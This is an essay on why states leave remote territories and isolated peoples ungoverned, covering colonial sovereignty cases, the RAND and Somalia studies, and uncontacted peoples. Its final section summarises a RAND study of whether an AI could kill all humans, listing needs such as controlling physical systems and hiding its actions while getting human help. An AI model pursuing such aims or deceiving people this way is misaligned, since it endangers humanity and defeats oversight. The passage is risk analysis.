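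Huber accepted, however, that no state can always act everywhere, and that longer gaps are tolerable in some places than in others. The Dutch had done little on Palmas. A senior colonial official who visited in November 1895 thought he was the first to do so, and the islanders told him that no ship had ever called there. But a Dutch table listed 88 taxpayers on the island, each owing one florin a year, and the islanders sold goods on larger islands to get the money. The Dutch had also given the headman a coat of arms in 1896, and a warship had called twice in 1898. Huber found this sufficient because one could not expect frequent acts of sovereignty on a small and distant island.

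The tax of 88 florins can hardly have paid for sending a warship, so the Dutch did not hold Palmas for its revenue. But the islanders were paying tax before most of them had seen a colonial official. They belonged to one of several native states under Dutch overlordship, and its ruler had long collected tribute from them in mats and rice. A historian who looked only for visits by officials would have mistaken Palmas for a refuge.

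Huber added that neighbouring states can fix their borders by treaty even in "scarcely explored continents", and that each can then keep the other out even if neither does much there. On this reasoning, proof that a government exercises authority is needed mainly where no border has been agreed. This fits Herbst's view better than the Berlin Act does.

The Permanent Court of International Justice went further in April 1933. Denmark had founded colonies on the south-western coast of Greenland from 1721 but had only a small presence in the east. In July 1931 Norway, whose hunters worked on the east coast, declared a stretch of it Norwegian, arguing that it belonged to nobody. Denmark asked the court to rule that it already owned the whole island.

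The judges required Denmark to show that it intended to act as sovereign over Greenland and had actually exercised some authority there, according to the text of the judgment on WorldCourts, a database of international cases. They noted that earlier tribunals had often accepted "very little" exercise of authority where the rival had no better claim, especially in thinly populated country. Until 1921, no government had disputed Denmark's claim to Greenland.

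Much of Denmark's evidence consisted of documents. Eighteenth-century ordinances had restricted foreign trade and banned violence against Greenlanders, and the judges held that these ordinances applied beyond the colonies. Denmark had also signed many commercial treaties that excluded Greenland, which suggested that the other signatories accepted its right to do so. For the period before 1814, the judges took into account the "Arctic and inaccessible character" of the land outside the colonies. They found Denmark's authority sufficient and Norway's occupation unlawful.

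Under the judgment, therefore, the harder land is to reach, and so the higher *C* is, the less a government has to do to own it. Legal ownership of a remote place is thus no evidence that its owner could have governed it. Nor does it suggest that the owner was merely indifferent, since ice kept ships from reaching the east coast until the early nineteenth century.

Cavell (2008), in *Historical Evidence and the Eastern Greenland Case*, concludes that the Danes did not really think they had title to all of Greenland before 1921. The article uses Danish documents that the judges in the case did not have, from the papers of the Canadian geographer Trevor Lloyd. By 1910 officials wanted to extend Danish rule to the whole island but feared that Britain or the United States would object. From 1915 Denmark asked other governments to agree to this extension, beginning with the United States, which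 wanted to buy the Danish islands in the Caribbean. When Britain hesitated in 1920, the Danes insisted that they had owned all of Greenland since 1721, which Cavell considers partly bluff.

She still thinks the judgment was right on other grounds, including a promise by Norway's foreign minister in 1919 not to make difficulties. But the case shows why official claims should not be read as a record of what officials believed. For decades, the Danish government had made no attempt to regulate the British, American and Norwegian hunters, whalers and explorers who moved freely around northern and eastern Greenland. That inaction is better evidence of how it regarded the area than its later statements in court.

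### Few officials and small budgets

Staff lists and accounts are less open to this kind of bluff because governments needed them to pay people. Anthony Kirk-Greene, a historian who had served as a district officer in Nigeria, used such records in *The Thin White Line* (1980) to count British administrators in Africa. In the late 1930s, Britain's tropical African colonies had about 1,200 administrators for about 43 million people, or one for every 36,000. Nigeria had one for every 54,000 people and Kenya one for every 19,000.

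Kenya had more administrators per head than Nigeria but fewer for its area, because Nigeria was far more densely populated. On rough estimates of population, Nigeria had one administrator for every 2,500 square kilometres and Kenya had one for every 3,600. The difference per head looks like a choice to govern more closely where there was more reason to, since Kenya had white settlers who wanted officials near them, while the British in northern Nigeria could rule through existing emirates. But the number of officials for a given area matters more for whether they could find people who wanted to avoid them.

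The counts also cover only British members of the administrative service, leaving out the police and the African clerks, messengers and chiefs who did most of the tax collecting. A ratio of one British officer to 54,000 people strongly suggests that Britain spent little on administrators, but it does little to show that those people were left ungoverned.

In *Hegemony on a Shoestring* (1992), Sara Berry explains that the British government expected each colony to cover its own costs, so governors had neither the money nor the staff to replace local authorities. They ruled through chiefs and what they took to be custom. This changed local society, because rival chiefs and families put forward competing versions of custom and officials had to keep deciding between them. In Berry's account, the shortage of money came first, and the theory of indirect rule gave officials a way to cope with it.

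On that account, a district officer could not have governed closely even if he had wanted to. But the limit on his spending was a political decision by the government in London, which could have paid for more. Since the capital's view is the relevant one for *B*, the thin administration counts as mostly a choice.

The French accounts support the same conclusion. A law of 1900 required French colonies to pay their own civil costs. Elise Huillery calculates in *The Black Man's Burden* (2014) that French West Africa took only 0.29 per cent of the French state's annual spending. Of this, 0.24 percentage points went on the military and central administration and 0.05 on the colony's development. French taxpayers supplied about 2 per cent of the colony's public revenue. Nearly all the rest came from West Africans, who also had to pay the high salaries of French officials.

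If France had spent ten times as much on French West Africa, the region would still have taken less than 3 per cent of the French budget, so it is hard to argue that France governed it thinly because it lacked the money. But Huillery's figures are averages for a vast territory and cannot show what it would have cost to govern a particular people in the Sahara or the hills. A government that can pay for many more officials may still be unable to make nomads stay where the officials can find them.

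Her results also make French West Africa as a whole a poor example of a refuge. The colonial state raised 98 per cent of its revenue locally, so it had reached a large part of the population even though it employed few Frenchmen.

### Rules for governing a frontier differently

In British India, officials recorded their decision not to govern some frontier peoples in the ordinary way. Benjamin Hopkins's *Ruling the Savage Periphery* (2020) centres on the Frontier Crimes Regulation, which the government first issued in 1872 for the Pashtun and Baluch borderlands in the north-west and revised in 1887 and 1901. The regulation let a British official move a case from the ordinary courts to a council of elders he had appointed. He could also punish a whole tribe for what one member had done by fining it or blockading its trade.

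Hopkins argues that the government deliberately ruled frontier peoples by confining them to what it called their own traditions, denying them the legal rights of other subjects, and making them economically dependent on the colonial state. This system needed few judges or police and left much of the work of control to the tribes. Officials used similar arrangements elsewhere in the British Empire, including Iraq and Kenya, and Hopkins compares them with American policy towards the Apache in Arizona. He therefore rejects the idea that the state had simply failed to reach the frontier.

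The regulation is good evidence that officials planned to govern the frontier cheaply, but weaker evidence that they could have governed it in the ordinary way. Before 1872 they had complained that the regular courts rarely convicted murderers on the frontier, because witnesses would not testify, and the new rules were partly a response to this. An official who could not get a conviction had a strong incentive to say that British law did not suit the Pashtuns.

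An 1873 regulation let officials in Bengal and Assam draw an "Inner Line" along the foot of the hills, which British subjects could not cross without a pass. It also limited outsiders' ability to acquire land beyond the line. Alexander Mackenzie, a Bengal official who wrote a history of this frontier in 1884, explained that the government left the peoples beyond the line to manage their own affairs and interfered only occasionally.

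The Inner Line is one of the better documented cases of a state that stayed out by choice. The government issued these rules the year after its successful Lushai expedition, so it was not disguising a recent defeat, and it later annexed those hills once it had a reason to. The restriction on acquiring land resembles the Qing boundary in Taiwan, since it held back planters whose advance had led to trouble. Officials seem to have cared more about avoiding expensive wars than about the hill peoples' rights, so the policy was at most a weak form of restraint.

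### Whether the papers prove a choice

The timing of such a document is the best guide to whether it records a choice or an excuse for failure. A decision to stay out is stronger evidence of choice if officials wrote it down before anyone had tried to go in, or after a success, as in the Lushai hills, than if they did so after a defeat. The audience also matters. Salisbury was speaking to Parliament and the Danish government was pleading a case, so they had more need to protect a reputation than officials writing to one another in private, though even those officials might have wanted to impress a superior.

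Budgets avoid most of these problems, but they show only what a government spent, not what governing successfully would have cost. Together, the papers make a strong case that Britain and France chose to govern most of their African land thinly, because both could have paid for far more government there. The case is much weaker for any one hill or desert people unless someone also recorded an estimate of what governing them would have required.

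Spruk (2026), in *Statehood Without Capacity*, uses the term "nominal statehood" for cases where a political unit has enough outside recognition for its claim to statehood to matter but too little ability to tax, police and administer. He argues that this condition can last if rival elites gain more from separate control than from a common government, and if foreign aid and recognition continue anyway.

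The distinction between recognition and capacity is useful, and Spruk's account may fit some governments after independence, but it does not fit the colonial cases well. France had plenty of capacity and used little of it in West Africa, whereas Spruk's theory is about states that lack capacity everywhere. His main application is to Palestine, where Israeli occupation also limits what any government can do, so the case can't easily show how much the elites' own choices matter. The theory does not address remote terrain or explain why a capable state would govern its capital closely and its mountains hardly at all.

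A paper claim could still affect people the claimant had never governed. In 1863 Denmark gave an Englishman named Tayler exclusive rights to trade, hunt and mine on Greenland's east coast, where it had no colony and few of the inhabitants can ever have met a Danish official. The minister who recommended the concession told the king that the Greenlanders living there must count as his subjects.

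## Field studies of so-called ungoverned spaces

Some governments still do very little on land that is legally theirs, and researchers can interview both the officials responsible and the people who live there. Much of this research began after al-Qaida attacked the United States from its base in Afghanistan on 11 September 2001. American officials feared that other remote, weakly governed land would shelter the next attackers, and began to call it ungoverned territory or ungoverned space. In *The myth of ‘ungoverned space’*, a note for the Italian institute T.wai, Mats Berdal of King's College London traces the thinking behind the term to the 1990s, when Western governments hoped to end civil wars in "failed states" by building states like their own.

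### How RAND scored the absence of the state

RAND's *Ungoverned Territories* (2007), a study by Angel Rabasa and colleagues for the US Air Force, defines an ungoverned territory as an area where a state has serious trouble establishing control. The definition covers failed states, badly guarded borders, and airspace that drug smugglers fly through.

The study compares eight regions, including the Pakistani-Afghan border, the North Caucasus, and an arc of islands and sea from Sulawesi in Indonesia to Mindanao in the Philippines. It scores each from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on two sets of variables. One set measures how far the state has lost control: how little its institutions reach into society, whether other groups use force, how poorly it controls its borders, and whether foreign states interfere. The other measures how well the region would suit terrorists, who need roads, telephones, money,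 a sympathetic population and a way to avoid notice.

RAND chose all eight regions because experts already thought they might become terrorist sanctuaries. The scores therefore can't show how often weakly governed land is dangerous. The sample leaves out remote districts that worried nobody, as military archives do.

Two regions could get the same score for different reasons, so the study also sorts them into three types. Governance is "contested" where an armed movement or a tribe rejects the state's authority, as in Mindanao. It is "incomplete" where the government wants to rule but lacks the money or competent officials. It is "abdicated" where the government gives up on a region because it thinks nothing cost-effective can be done there or has little in common with the people. Incomplete governance roughly corresponds to *C* exceeding *B*, and abdicated governance to *C* exceeding *Y*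 + *T*. Contested governance could fit either case, since armed resistance raises both the cost of control and the threat.

The types are hard to apply, since the North Caucasus serves as an example of all three and Sulawesi of two. RAND attributes much of the lack of government to inaccessibility, by which it means mountains, jungle and desert. It adds that such land is usually poor and thinly settled, which gives governments less incentive to build roads. Low yield may therefore explain some of what RAND counts as inaccessibility.

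### Who governs when the state does not

In their essay collection *Ungoverned Spaces* (2010), the political scientists Clunan and Trinkunas object to the term. According to a review by Dimić (2011), they prefer "alternatively governed spaces", because local strongmen make and enforce the rules in many supposed no-go areas. According to *Ungoverned Space, Fragile States, and Global Threats*, Clunan thinks that calling a place ungoverned passes judgement on how people there govern it. She also denies that such places always result from a state's incapacity.

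Somalia is the usual example. No government has controlled the whole country since the dictator Siad Barre fell in January 1991. Afterward, clan elders settled disputes under customary law, and businessmen paid for Islamic courts and hired their own guards. Some towns also had working municipal governments, which *State Failure, State-Building, and Prospects for a “Functional Failed State” in Somalia* credits with providing basic security and services.

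Menkhaus (2007), in *Governance without Government in Somalia*, argues that people who profited from the fighting could later acquire an interest in order, a shift he calls "from warlord to landlord". A militia leader who has bought houses and shops wants safe streets, but he may not want a finance ministry that can tax him. The UK government's *Somalia case study* describes a similar interest among politicians, who can collect foreign aid for rebuilding the state as long as the work remains unfinished.

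This kind of unwillingness differs from the kind Herbst describes. A Somali government might gain from extending its rule even after paying for it, while the individuals in charge would lose. Private interests also drove Rome's generals, but towards conquest.

Residents also had reasons to keep the state weak. Stremlau's *Governance Without Government in the Somali Territories* (2019) describes Barre's state as predatory and considers arguments that statelessness might be preferable. If people remember a government mainly for what it took from them, they are likely to resist the next one, which makes it harder to establish. A police post can therefore be empty because politicians are unwilling to staff it or because residents resist it.

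Berdal warns against assuming that local arrangements are good for the people under them. Some are violent and exploitative, and exist mainly to enrich the people who run them. A village that pays an armed group for protection is outside the state's effective rule, but its people still pay a kind of tax and live under armed men.

### Al-Qaida's trouble in Somalia

If the lack of a state made a country a good hiding place, Somalia should have suited al-Qaida very well in the early 1990s. The Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy in West Point tested this in *Al-Qa’ida’s (Mis)Adventures in the Horn of Africa* (2007), using 27 captured documents, mostly from 1992 to 1994.

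Al-Qaida had sent members to Somalia to find recruits and set up bases. Somalis extorted money from them and betrayed them, and they got caught in clan conflicts they did not understand. They were foreigners, and their severe form of Islam differed from the moderate Sufi traditions of most Somalis. Somalis who joined them risked losing their clan's protection and got little in return. The area around Luuq, in the south-west, was so weakly governed that it seemed a good place for training camps, but it was too hard to supply to be of much military use. The Washington Examiner's *Somalia too tough for al Qaeda?* quotes the centre as concluding that al-Qaida "achieved none of these objectives", which included a safe haven and popular support.

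Al-Qaida did better in Kenya, where it bombed the American embassy in 1998, than in Somalia. The Kenyan state was too weak to police it effectively, but the country was fairly stable and had the basic infrastructure that Somalia lacked. Kenya's sovereignty also kept foreign armies out. Somalia had no government that could do this, and Ethiopia raided the bases of a Somali Islamist group at Luuq in 1996 and 1997. So formal sovereignty can protect people hiding from a foreign power, even where the government barely controls the area.

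The documents are good evidence about these men, though operatives writing to their superiors may have exaggerated their difficulties or achievements. Later events limit what the documents show about Somalia as a base. Al-Shabaab, a Somali Islamist movement, grew up there in the 2000s. The Combating Terrorism Center reports an al-Qaida member's claim that al-Shabaab formed without organisational ties to al-Qaida, which then had only a handful of people in Somalia. The movement pledged loyalty to al-Qaida in 2012. The Intercept (2024) reports that the US military's Africa Command has called it al-Qaida's largest and most active network, and that Islamist violence in Somalia killed a record 7,643 people in 2023. Somalia was therefore a poor base for foreigners in the 1990s but later became a good one for a Somali movement whose members knew the clans.

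The most useful finding for the question of refuges is that al-Qaida faced many of the same obstacles as governments. Bad roads, scarce supplies and rival local authorities made it expensive to stay, even though it was not trying to collect taxes. This supports the idea that some places are hard for any outsider to hold. But al-Qaida was a small organisation with little money, so its failure is weak evidence about what a rich state could have done. It also needed Somalis as recruits, guides and hosts. An attacker that needed nothing from them could have ignored their opinion of its religion, but it would still have had to supply its forces.

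### Objections to the idea of state failure

Some scholars of African politics reject the idea of state failure, which underlies much of the writing on ungoverned space. In *Neo-patrimonialism and the discourse of state failure in Africa* (2012), Wai argues that researchers measure African states against an ideal described by the German sociologist Max Weber, in which the state alone controls the use of force. Weber meant it as a tool for comparison, and Wai points out that no modern state has ever fully matched it.

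Wai also thinks researchers may mistake the formation of a state for its failure. France went through revolutions and wars between 1789 and 1870, and the United States fought a civil war more than 80 years after declaring independence. Historians usually treat these events as stages in the making of those states. When Wai was writing, African states had been independent for about 50 years on average. Colonial governments had put them together hastily to serve their own interests. Wai objects that studies of state failure look for causes inside African societies and leave out colonial rule and the continuing power of rich countries.

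The comparison is a fair warning against treating a weak government as a permanent feature of a place. But people can usually tell only in hindsight whether a period of disorder was a stage in building a state. Wai's argument also mainly concerns how observers explain what they see, and does not show that they are wrong when they report that a district has no working court.

The definitions that Wai quotes cause a more direct problem, because they combine the two explanations of why refuges survived. The political scientist Jean-Germain Gros calls a state failed if its authorities are "either unable or unwilling" to do their part under the social contract, and RAND defines ungovernability in almost the same words. A ranking of states by degree of failure therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

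### Unable, unwilling, or ruling through others

A state without officials in a district may also be ruling it through somebody else, much as colonial governments did through chiefs. The RAND study gives an example from William Reno, a political scientist who reviewed it. Siaka Stevens, who ruled Sierra Leone until 1985, seems to have deliberately dismantled his own bureaucracy and governed largely through the enterprises and militias of a business partner, Jamil Said Mohamed. Someone counting tax offices would have concluded that the state could not govern, even though traders probably knew whose permission they needed.

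Pakistan's tribal areas on the Afghan border are a harder case. RAND lists the border region under incomplete governance, which implies that the government tried but lacked the means to rule it, but RAND's own history of the area describes something closer to a choice. Pakistan let the tribes run their own affairs under officials called political agents, who could use payments and threats to influence them, and it kept the Frontier Crimes Regulation that the British had introduced. After al-Qaida and Taliban fighters fled there from Afghanistan, the army moved against militants in 2004 and met strong armed resistance. In 2018 Pakistan repealed the regulation and merged the areas into a neighbouring province. The government changed its policy after the threat grew, as the indifference explanation predicts, but the resistance suggests that closer rule would always have taken a large effort.

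Researchers can investigate such cases through interviews, asking who appoints the headman, who pays the militia, and whether local people have asked for a police post and been refused. Menkhaus uses the term "mediated state" for a weak government that negotiates access to a region through the authorities already there. A clan elder in that arrangement can often explain what he gives the government and what he gets in return.

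Researchers should treat officials' explanations as cautiously as those of colonial officers. A minister who depends on foreign aid has an incentive to say that the government wants to rule the region but can't afford to. Few politicians would tell an interviewer that they profit from disorder, so researchers have to infer it from what politicians do when they get more money.

Somalia is a rough test because donors put billions of dollars into security and government there after 2012. If a lack of money had been the main obstacle, the state's reach should have grown a great deal. African Arguments' *A seat at the UN Security Council, a state on the brink* (2025) says that the money instead fostered a "political marketplace", in which politicians trade power through access to funds. That suggests the state was unwilling to extend its reach, although it could not spend the money that politicians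 kept on control.

The Somali government's failure to control its territory looks more like inability than choice. In December 2022 government troops and allied clan militias captured Adan Yabaal, a town north of Mogadishu that al-Shabaab had used as a base, but al-Shabaab retook it in April 2025. In December 2024 the forces of Jubaland, a regional state in the south, drove federal troops out of Ras Kamboni, near the Kenyan border. In April 2025 the federal government held Mogadishu with the help of African Union soldiers, while al-Shabaab controlled much of the countryside in the south and centre, where it ran courts and collected taxes. Somaliland, in the north-west, declared independence in 1991 and still had its own government and army in 2025.

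The federal government had sent soldiers to both Adan Yabaal and Ras Kamboni, so indifference can't explain why it lost them. At Adan Yabaal it had also relied on clan militias it did not fully control. All three explanations therefore apply somewhere in Somalia, and a single label for the whole country would obscure this.

### Why earlier refuges may have been different

Somalia took a seat on the UN Security Council in January 2025, although its government did not control most of its territory. Other states kept recognising the government and sending it aid. Few rulers before the twentieth century had this kind of support. Somali politicians' interest in a weak state depends partly on this recognition and aid, so it is a poor guide to what earlier rulers wanted.

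Modern states also have aircraft and satellites, which make it easier to find and attack people in remote country, but those people may have phones and automatic rifles. RAND cites a Yemeni government estimate from the early 2000s of 50 million guns for about 19 million people, though a UN survey implied fewer than 8 million. Even with the lower number, collecting taxes by force would be dangerous. Premodern armies faced defenders without phones or automatic rifles, so a modern army's failure to hold a valley does not show that a premodern army would have failed there.

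Interviews cannot establish why historical rulers left refuges alone, because living memory is too short. About twenty years after Barre fell, World Politics Review's *Somalia’s 20-Year Experiment in Hybrid Governance* reported that 73 per cent of Somalis were under 30. Informal local government was almost the only political order they had known. They could describe how a clan court worked, but most could say little from experience about how Barre's officials had governed, and nothing about why an eighteenth-century sultan had left their ancestors alone.

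## Peoples whom modern states could reach and leave alone by law

Some present-day governments have sent people into a refuge and later banned further visits. An inability to reach these refuges can't explain why their inhabitants are still there. Officials have often given their reasons for the bans in public.

### India and the Sentinelese

North Sentinel, a forested island about the size of Manhattan in India's Andaman archipelago, is home to a people whom outsiders call the Sentinelese. Nobody knows how many of them there are. The 2011 census gives 15, a minister said 50 in 2019, and the anthropologist T. N. Pandit guesses 80 to 100. In Down To Earth's *Leave the Sentinelese alone*, Pandit describes landing in 1967 with other scientists, armed police and naval men. They walked about a kilometre into the forest and came to a camp of 18 huts with fires still burning, while the islanders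 hid and watched.

The islanders shot many arrows at teams that returned in 1970 and 1973, according to The Independent. In 1974 another team left gifts on the beach, including a doll and a live pig. The islanders speared both and shot a filmmaker in the thigh, according to *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) by the campaign group Survival International. Officials kept bringing coconuts through the 1980s. In 1991 several dozen islanders came down to the water unarmed and took the gifts by hand, although a boy drew a knife when Pandit got too close to the shore.

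India's visits to the Sentinelese stopped in 1996, according to Malay Mail (2017). In Gulf Times' *Respect Sentinelese tribe, says expert*, Pandit links the hands-off policy to infections among the Jarawa, another Andaman people. Wallace (2018) writes in *Death of American missionary could put this indigenous tribe's survival at risk* that the Jarawa laid down their bows in the late 1990s and have had two deadly measles outbreaks since. Because those outbreaks came after the visits stopped, they may explain why India kept the policy, but probably not why it ended the visits.

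Officials had older evidence that contact did harm, however. The British estimated that 5,000 indigenous people lived in the Andamans when they founded a penal settlement there in 1858. Pandit puts the present number at about 700 and says that the peoples in closest contact with outsiders suffered most. Activists were also calling contact destructive, and several Latin American governments were turning against it.

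A 1956 regulation already let the Indian government reserve land for the islands' peoples when officials were running the gift trips, so India did not need a new law to end them. The reserve now includes the sea for 5 kilometres around North Sentinel, and Coast Guard ships and aircraft patrol it. In NDTV's *1 Confrontational Incident Reported With Sentinelese In 10 Years* (2019), a minister calls the policy "eyes-on and hands-off". India would have little reason to pay for the patrols if it merely had no use for the island.

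In 2006 the islanders killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore while they slept. A helicopter crew tried to recover the bodies but gave up when archers shot at them. In November 2018 the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had paid fishermen to take him there. Police arrested several fishermen and, as The Hindu reports, opened a murder case against unknown islanders. They made at least two trips to look for Chau's body, then stopped after anthropologists and Survival International urged them to. An officer quoted in Scroll.in's *Andaman to suspend expeditions to retrieve body of US missionary* said the trips put the Sentinelese at risk and seemed futile.

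According to The Irish Times' *India has no plans to recover body of missionary killed by tribe*, the authorities concluded that they could not retrieve the body without provoking further conflict. India would easily have won that conflict. In 2006 India had much the same grievance as Japan did when it landed troops in Taiwan in 1874, and far better means of acting on it. But the Sentinelese do not raid other islands, so India could prevent more deaths by keeping people away.

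The patrols do not stop everyone. In March 2025 Mykhailo Polyakov, a 24-year-old American YouTuber, landed on his third attempt, left a can of Diet Coke and met nobody. Police arrested him two days later. An officer told the Associated Press that outsiders could endanger the tribe's survival. The charges carry up to five years in prison, according to The Boston Globe's *YouTuber is arrested after leaving Diet Coke on isolated tribe's island*. The Wave Andaman reported that he got bail in April but had to stay in the islands until the verdict.

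### Why Brazil and Peru stopped seeking contact

For most of the twentieth century, Brazilian government scouts used metal tools and food to draw isolated groups out of the forest, often ahead of roads and settlers. In 1987 FUNAI, the Indigenous affairs agency, reversed the policy. Its agents now look for abandoned shelters, gardens and hunting trails, work out which land a group uses, and try to keep other people off it. They may make contact only if the group's survival is in danger. In 1998 Brazil gave full legal recognition to the Massaco territory for a people no outsider had yet seen.

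The main reason for the change was disease. Survival International, a campaign group, claims that disease typically kills more than 80 per cent of newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon, and some known cases come close to that figure. The Panará numbered several hundred when government scouts contacted them in 1973, as a road crossed their land. Two years later, 79 were left.

FUNAI's field agents pressed for the new policy after seeing the results of contact. They had usually reached the people they looked for, so they were not hiding a failure. One of them, José Carlos Meirelles, said in 2010 that the population his team had watched over for 20 years had grown. He was defending his life's work, but agents can check whether a population is growing by counting houses and gardens from the air.

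Peru began creating reserves for isolated peoples in 1990, a few years after disease killed roughly half of the Nahua following contact with loggers. A 2006 law set common rules for the reserves. It bans settlement and most other activity by outsiders, but lets the government permit resource extraction when it considers this a public necessity. The Camisea gas project, Peru's largest, operates partly inside the reserve where the Nahua live.

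Peruvian politicians have attacked the policy of leaving isolated peoples alone. In 2007 President Alan García said that environmentalists had invented the uncontacted Amazon native to block oil drilling. In 2023 members of Congress proposed a bill to open the reserves but shelved it after a campaign by Indigenous organisations and Survival International.

### How many groups remain

Survival International's 2025 count is at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries. The organisation defines them as Indigenous people who avoid outsiders and have no permanent relationship with them. Brazil has 124, Peru 28, Colombia 18 and Bolivia 13. Only eight are in Asia and the Pacific. The researchers used government records, their own visits and interviews with neighbouring peoples and anthropologists. They added a little-known group only if they had well-tested direct accounts from at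 least two sources or government-verified evidence.

The total mixes two ways of counting. Brazil lists each group separately, including eight groups of uncontacted Yanomami, while Venezuela's five possible groups count as one people. Survival International acknowledges that counting groups everywhere would give a higher number. It estimated at least 70 in 2000 and attributes the rise since then largely to better evidence, so the rise does not show that more people are living in isolation. The groups range in size from a few survivors to the Mashco Piro of Peru, who number about 750.

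According to the same study, resource extraction and other business activity threaten 96 per cent of the groups. Logging directly threatens nearly 65 per cent, mining more than 40 per cent and agribusiness more than 20 per cent. Drug traffickers threaten more than 30 per cent, and missionaries are trying to reach more than one in six. Survival International expects more than 90 groups to disappear within ten years if this continues. The organisation wants governments to act, so it has a reason to stress the danger. It also could not properly assess parts of Colombia or West Papua.

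### Restraint or low yield

Another reason Pandit gives for not hurrying into contact with the Sentinelese is that their island has no gold, silver, oil or gas, and no strategic use. If he is right, *Y* is close to zero, and so is *T* as long as people stay away, so India gives up almost nothing by leaving the island alone. North Sentinel is therefore excellent evidence against the idea that refuges survived because states could not reach them. It is a weak test of restraint, though, because restraint requires a government to give up something of value.

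India has been much less careful with the Shompen, most of whom also reject contact. They live on Great Nicobar, near the shipping route into the Strait of Malacca, where the government plans a large industrial port. The 1956 regulation covers both islands, so the value of the land is the most obvious reason for the difference. It may also matter that some Shompen already deal with outsiders and that the Shompen share their island with other people.

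In 1999 Ecuador created a zone permanently closed to extraction for the Tagaeri and Taromenane, relatives of the Waorani, on land that it knew might contain oil. It did not fix the boundaries until 2007, when it added a buffer zone 10 kilometres wide. That year it also proposed leaving the oil in two nearby blocks, 31 and 43, in the ground. When the proposal failed, the government had the area declared of national interest and assigned the blocks to a public company. Despite evidence of isolated people at another field, Armadillo, a private company argued that it should be allowed to explore there because the field lay outside the protected area.

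The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against Ecuador in a judgment published in March 2025, its first on peoples in voluntary isolation. According to the court's summary, *For the First Time, the I/A Court H.R. Rules on the Scope* (2025), the judges held that respect for a people's choice to remain isolated must guide any assessment of a state's actions. A government must take precautions against contact and stop others from forcing it. The judges accepted that the zone Ecuador had set aside for these peoples could be an effective safeguard, but found that the state had been slow to mark it out and had not kept intruders away.

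The case also covered attacks on isolated people in 2003, 2006 and 2013. In 2013, the attackers abducted two sisters, aged about six and two, and gave them to Waorani families. No state agents took part, but the judges held Ecuador responsible for deaths in the 2013 attack because it knew of the immediate danger and did not take suitable measures. They ordered it to expand the protected area and monitor threats better, as Mongabay reports in *Ecuador must improve conditions for uncontacted Indigenous communities, human rights court rules* (2025).

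The strongest sign of restraint in Ecuador came from its voters, who chose in a 2023 referendum to keep the oil of Block 43 underground indefinitely, although the country was already earning money from it. Many of them may have been thinking more of the forest or the climate than of the Tagaeri. The judges said Ecuador must honour the result, according to Surma (2025) in *Landmark Ruling on Uncontacted Indigenous Rights Strikes at Oil Industry*.

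Brazil gives up more under its policy than India does. In Brazil, 88 uncontacted groups and their neighbours live on 75 million hectares that the state recognises to some extent as Indigenous land, an area almost as large as Turkey. Much of it has commercially valuable timber or minerals. But another 36 uncontacted groups live on land with no such status, and recognition did not keep gold miners from returning to Yanomami territory in the late 2010s.

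Distance still slows loggers and miners down, and the islanders' arrows helped persuade Indian officials that visitors were unwelcome. Neither would stop a modern state determined to get in. These peoples' survival depends mainly on whether the state thinks they should be left alone and will pay to make its own citizens obey.

### The case for controlled contact

The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in *Science* in 2015 that governments should plan contact with isolated peoples. They thought that small isolated populations were unlikely to survive in the long run and that loggers, miners or traffickers would sooner or later reach them, bringing no medical care. They argued that a well-organised expedition with a medical team that stayed on could prevent most of the deaths from contact. They also thought that many isolated people hide out of fear and might welcome peaceful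 contact. In 2014 a small group came out of the forest in Acre, in western Brazil, and caught a respiratory infection. A government medical team treated them, and all reportedly survived.

Opponents reply that nobody can ask isolated people for consent without first exposing them to the danger. People also tend to lose their land after contact, even when they survive the diseases. Missionaries contacted Penti Baihua's Waorani community in 1973, and he told Survival International that his isolated relatives would do better to stay in the forest. Survival International campaigns against contact and so has a reason to publish such testimony, but Baihua has lived both in isolation and in contact with outsiders.

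The disagreement depends partly on how likely uncontrolled contact is. In an invented example, planned contact kills 10 per cent of a group and uncontrolled contact kills 50 per cent. Fewer people die on average if the group is left alone, as long as the chance of uncontrolled contact stays below 20 per cent. If that chance is 1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance passes 20 per cent after about 22 years. If guards cut it to 0.1 per cent a year, that takes about 220 years. On these numbers, isolation makes sense for an island protected by a coast guard, but Walker and Hill's case for planned contact is much stronger on an unpatrolled logging frontier.

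But the governments that would have to pay for doctors for years after a contact expedition are the same ones that leave such frontiers unguarded. Survival International says that officials under Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022, conspired to suppress evidence of uncontacted people in the Ituna Itatá territory so that ranchers could have the land. The same officials would have been in charge of any planned contact there.

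## Scenario studies and forecasts of whether an AI could reach everyone

Governments can reach the most isolated peoples alive, so an AI that controlled ships and aircraft could presumably reach them too. Killing everyone would be a much larger task, because the AI would also have to find the people who fled the cities. Nobody can test whether it could do this, so some researchers have worked through scenarios and others have asked people for forecasts.

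### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team, which also included an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. The equivalent for a state would be to set *Y* and *T* aside and ask whether *C* exceeds *B*.

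The team considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. It thought a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and scattered for the explosions, fallout and resulting cold to kill them all. It considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team also concluded that deliberately heating the planet could in principle make all of it uninhabitable for people.

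Vermeer writes that causing extinction in any of these ways would be immensely hard and could not happen by accident, but the team could not rule it out. An AI would need to have extinction as its goal, control the physical systems involved, get people to help it while hiding its actions, and keep operating without people. The last requirement matters most for remote communities, because the AI would still have to reach them after the society that maintained its machines had collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) likewise reports that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could do great damage if people gave it that goal, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

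### When dispersal helps

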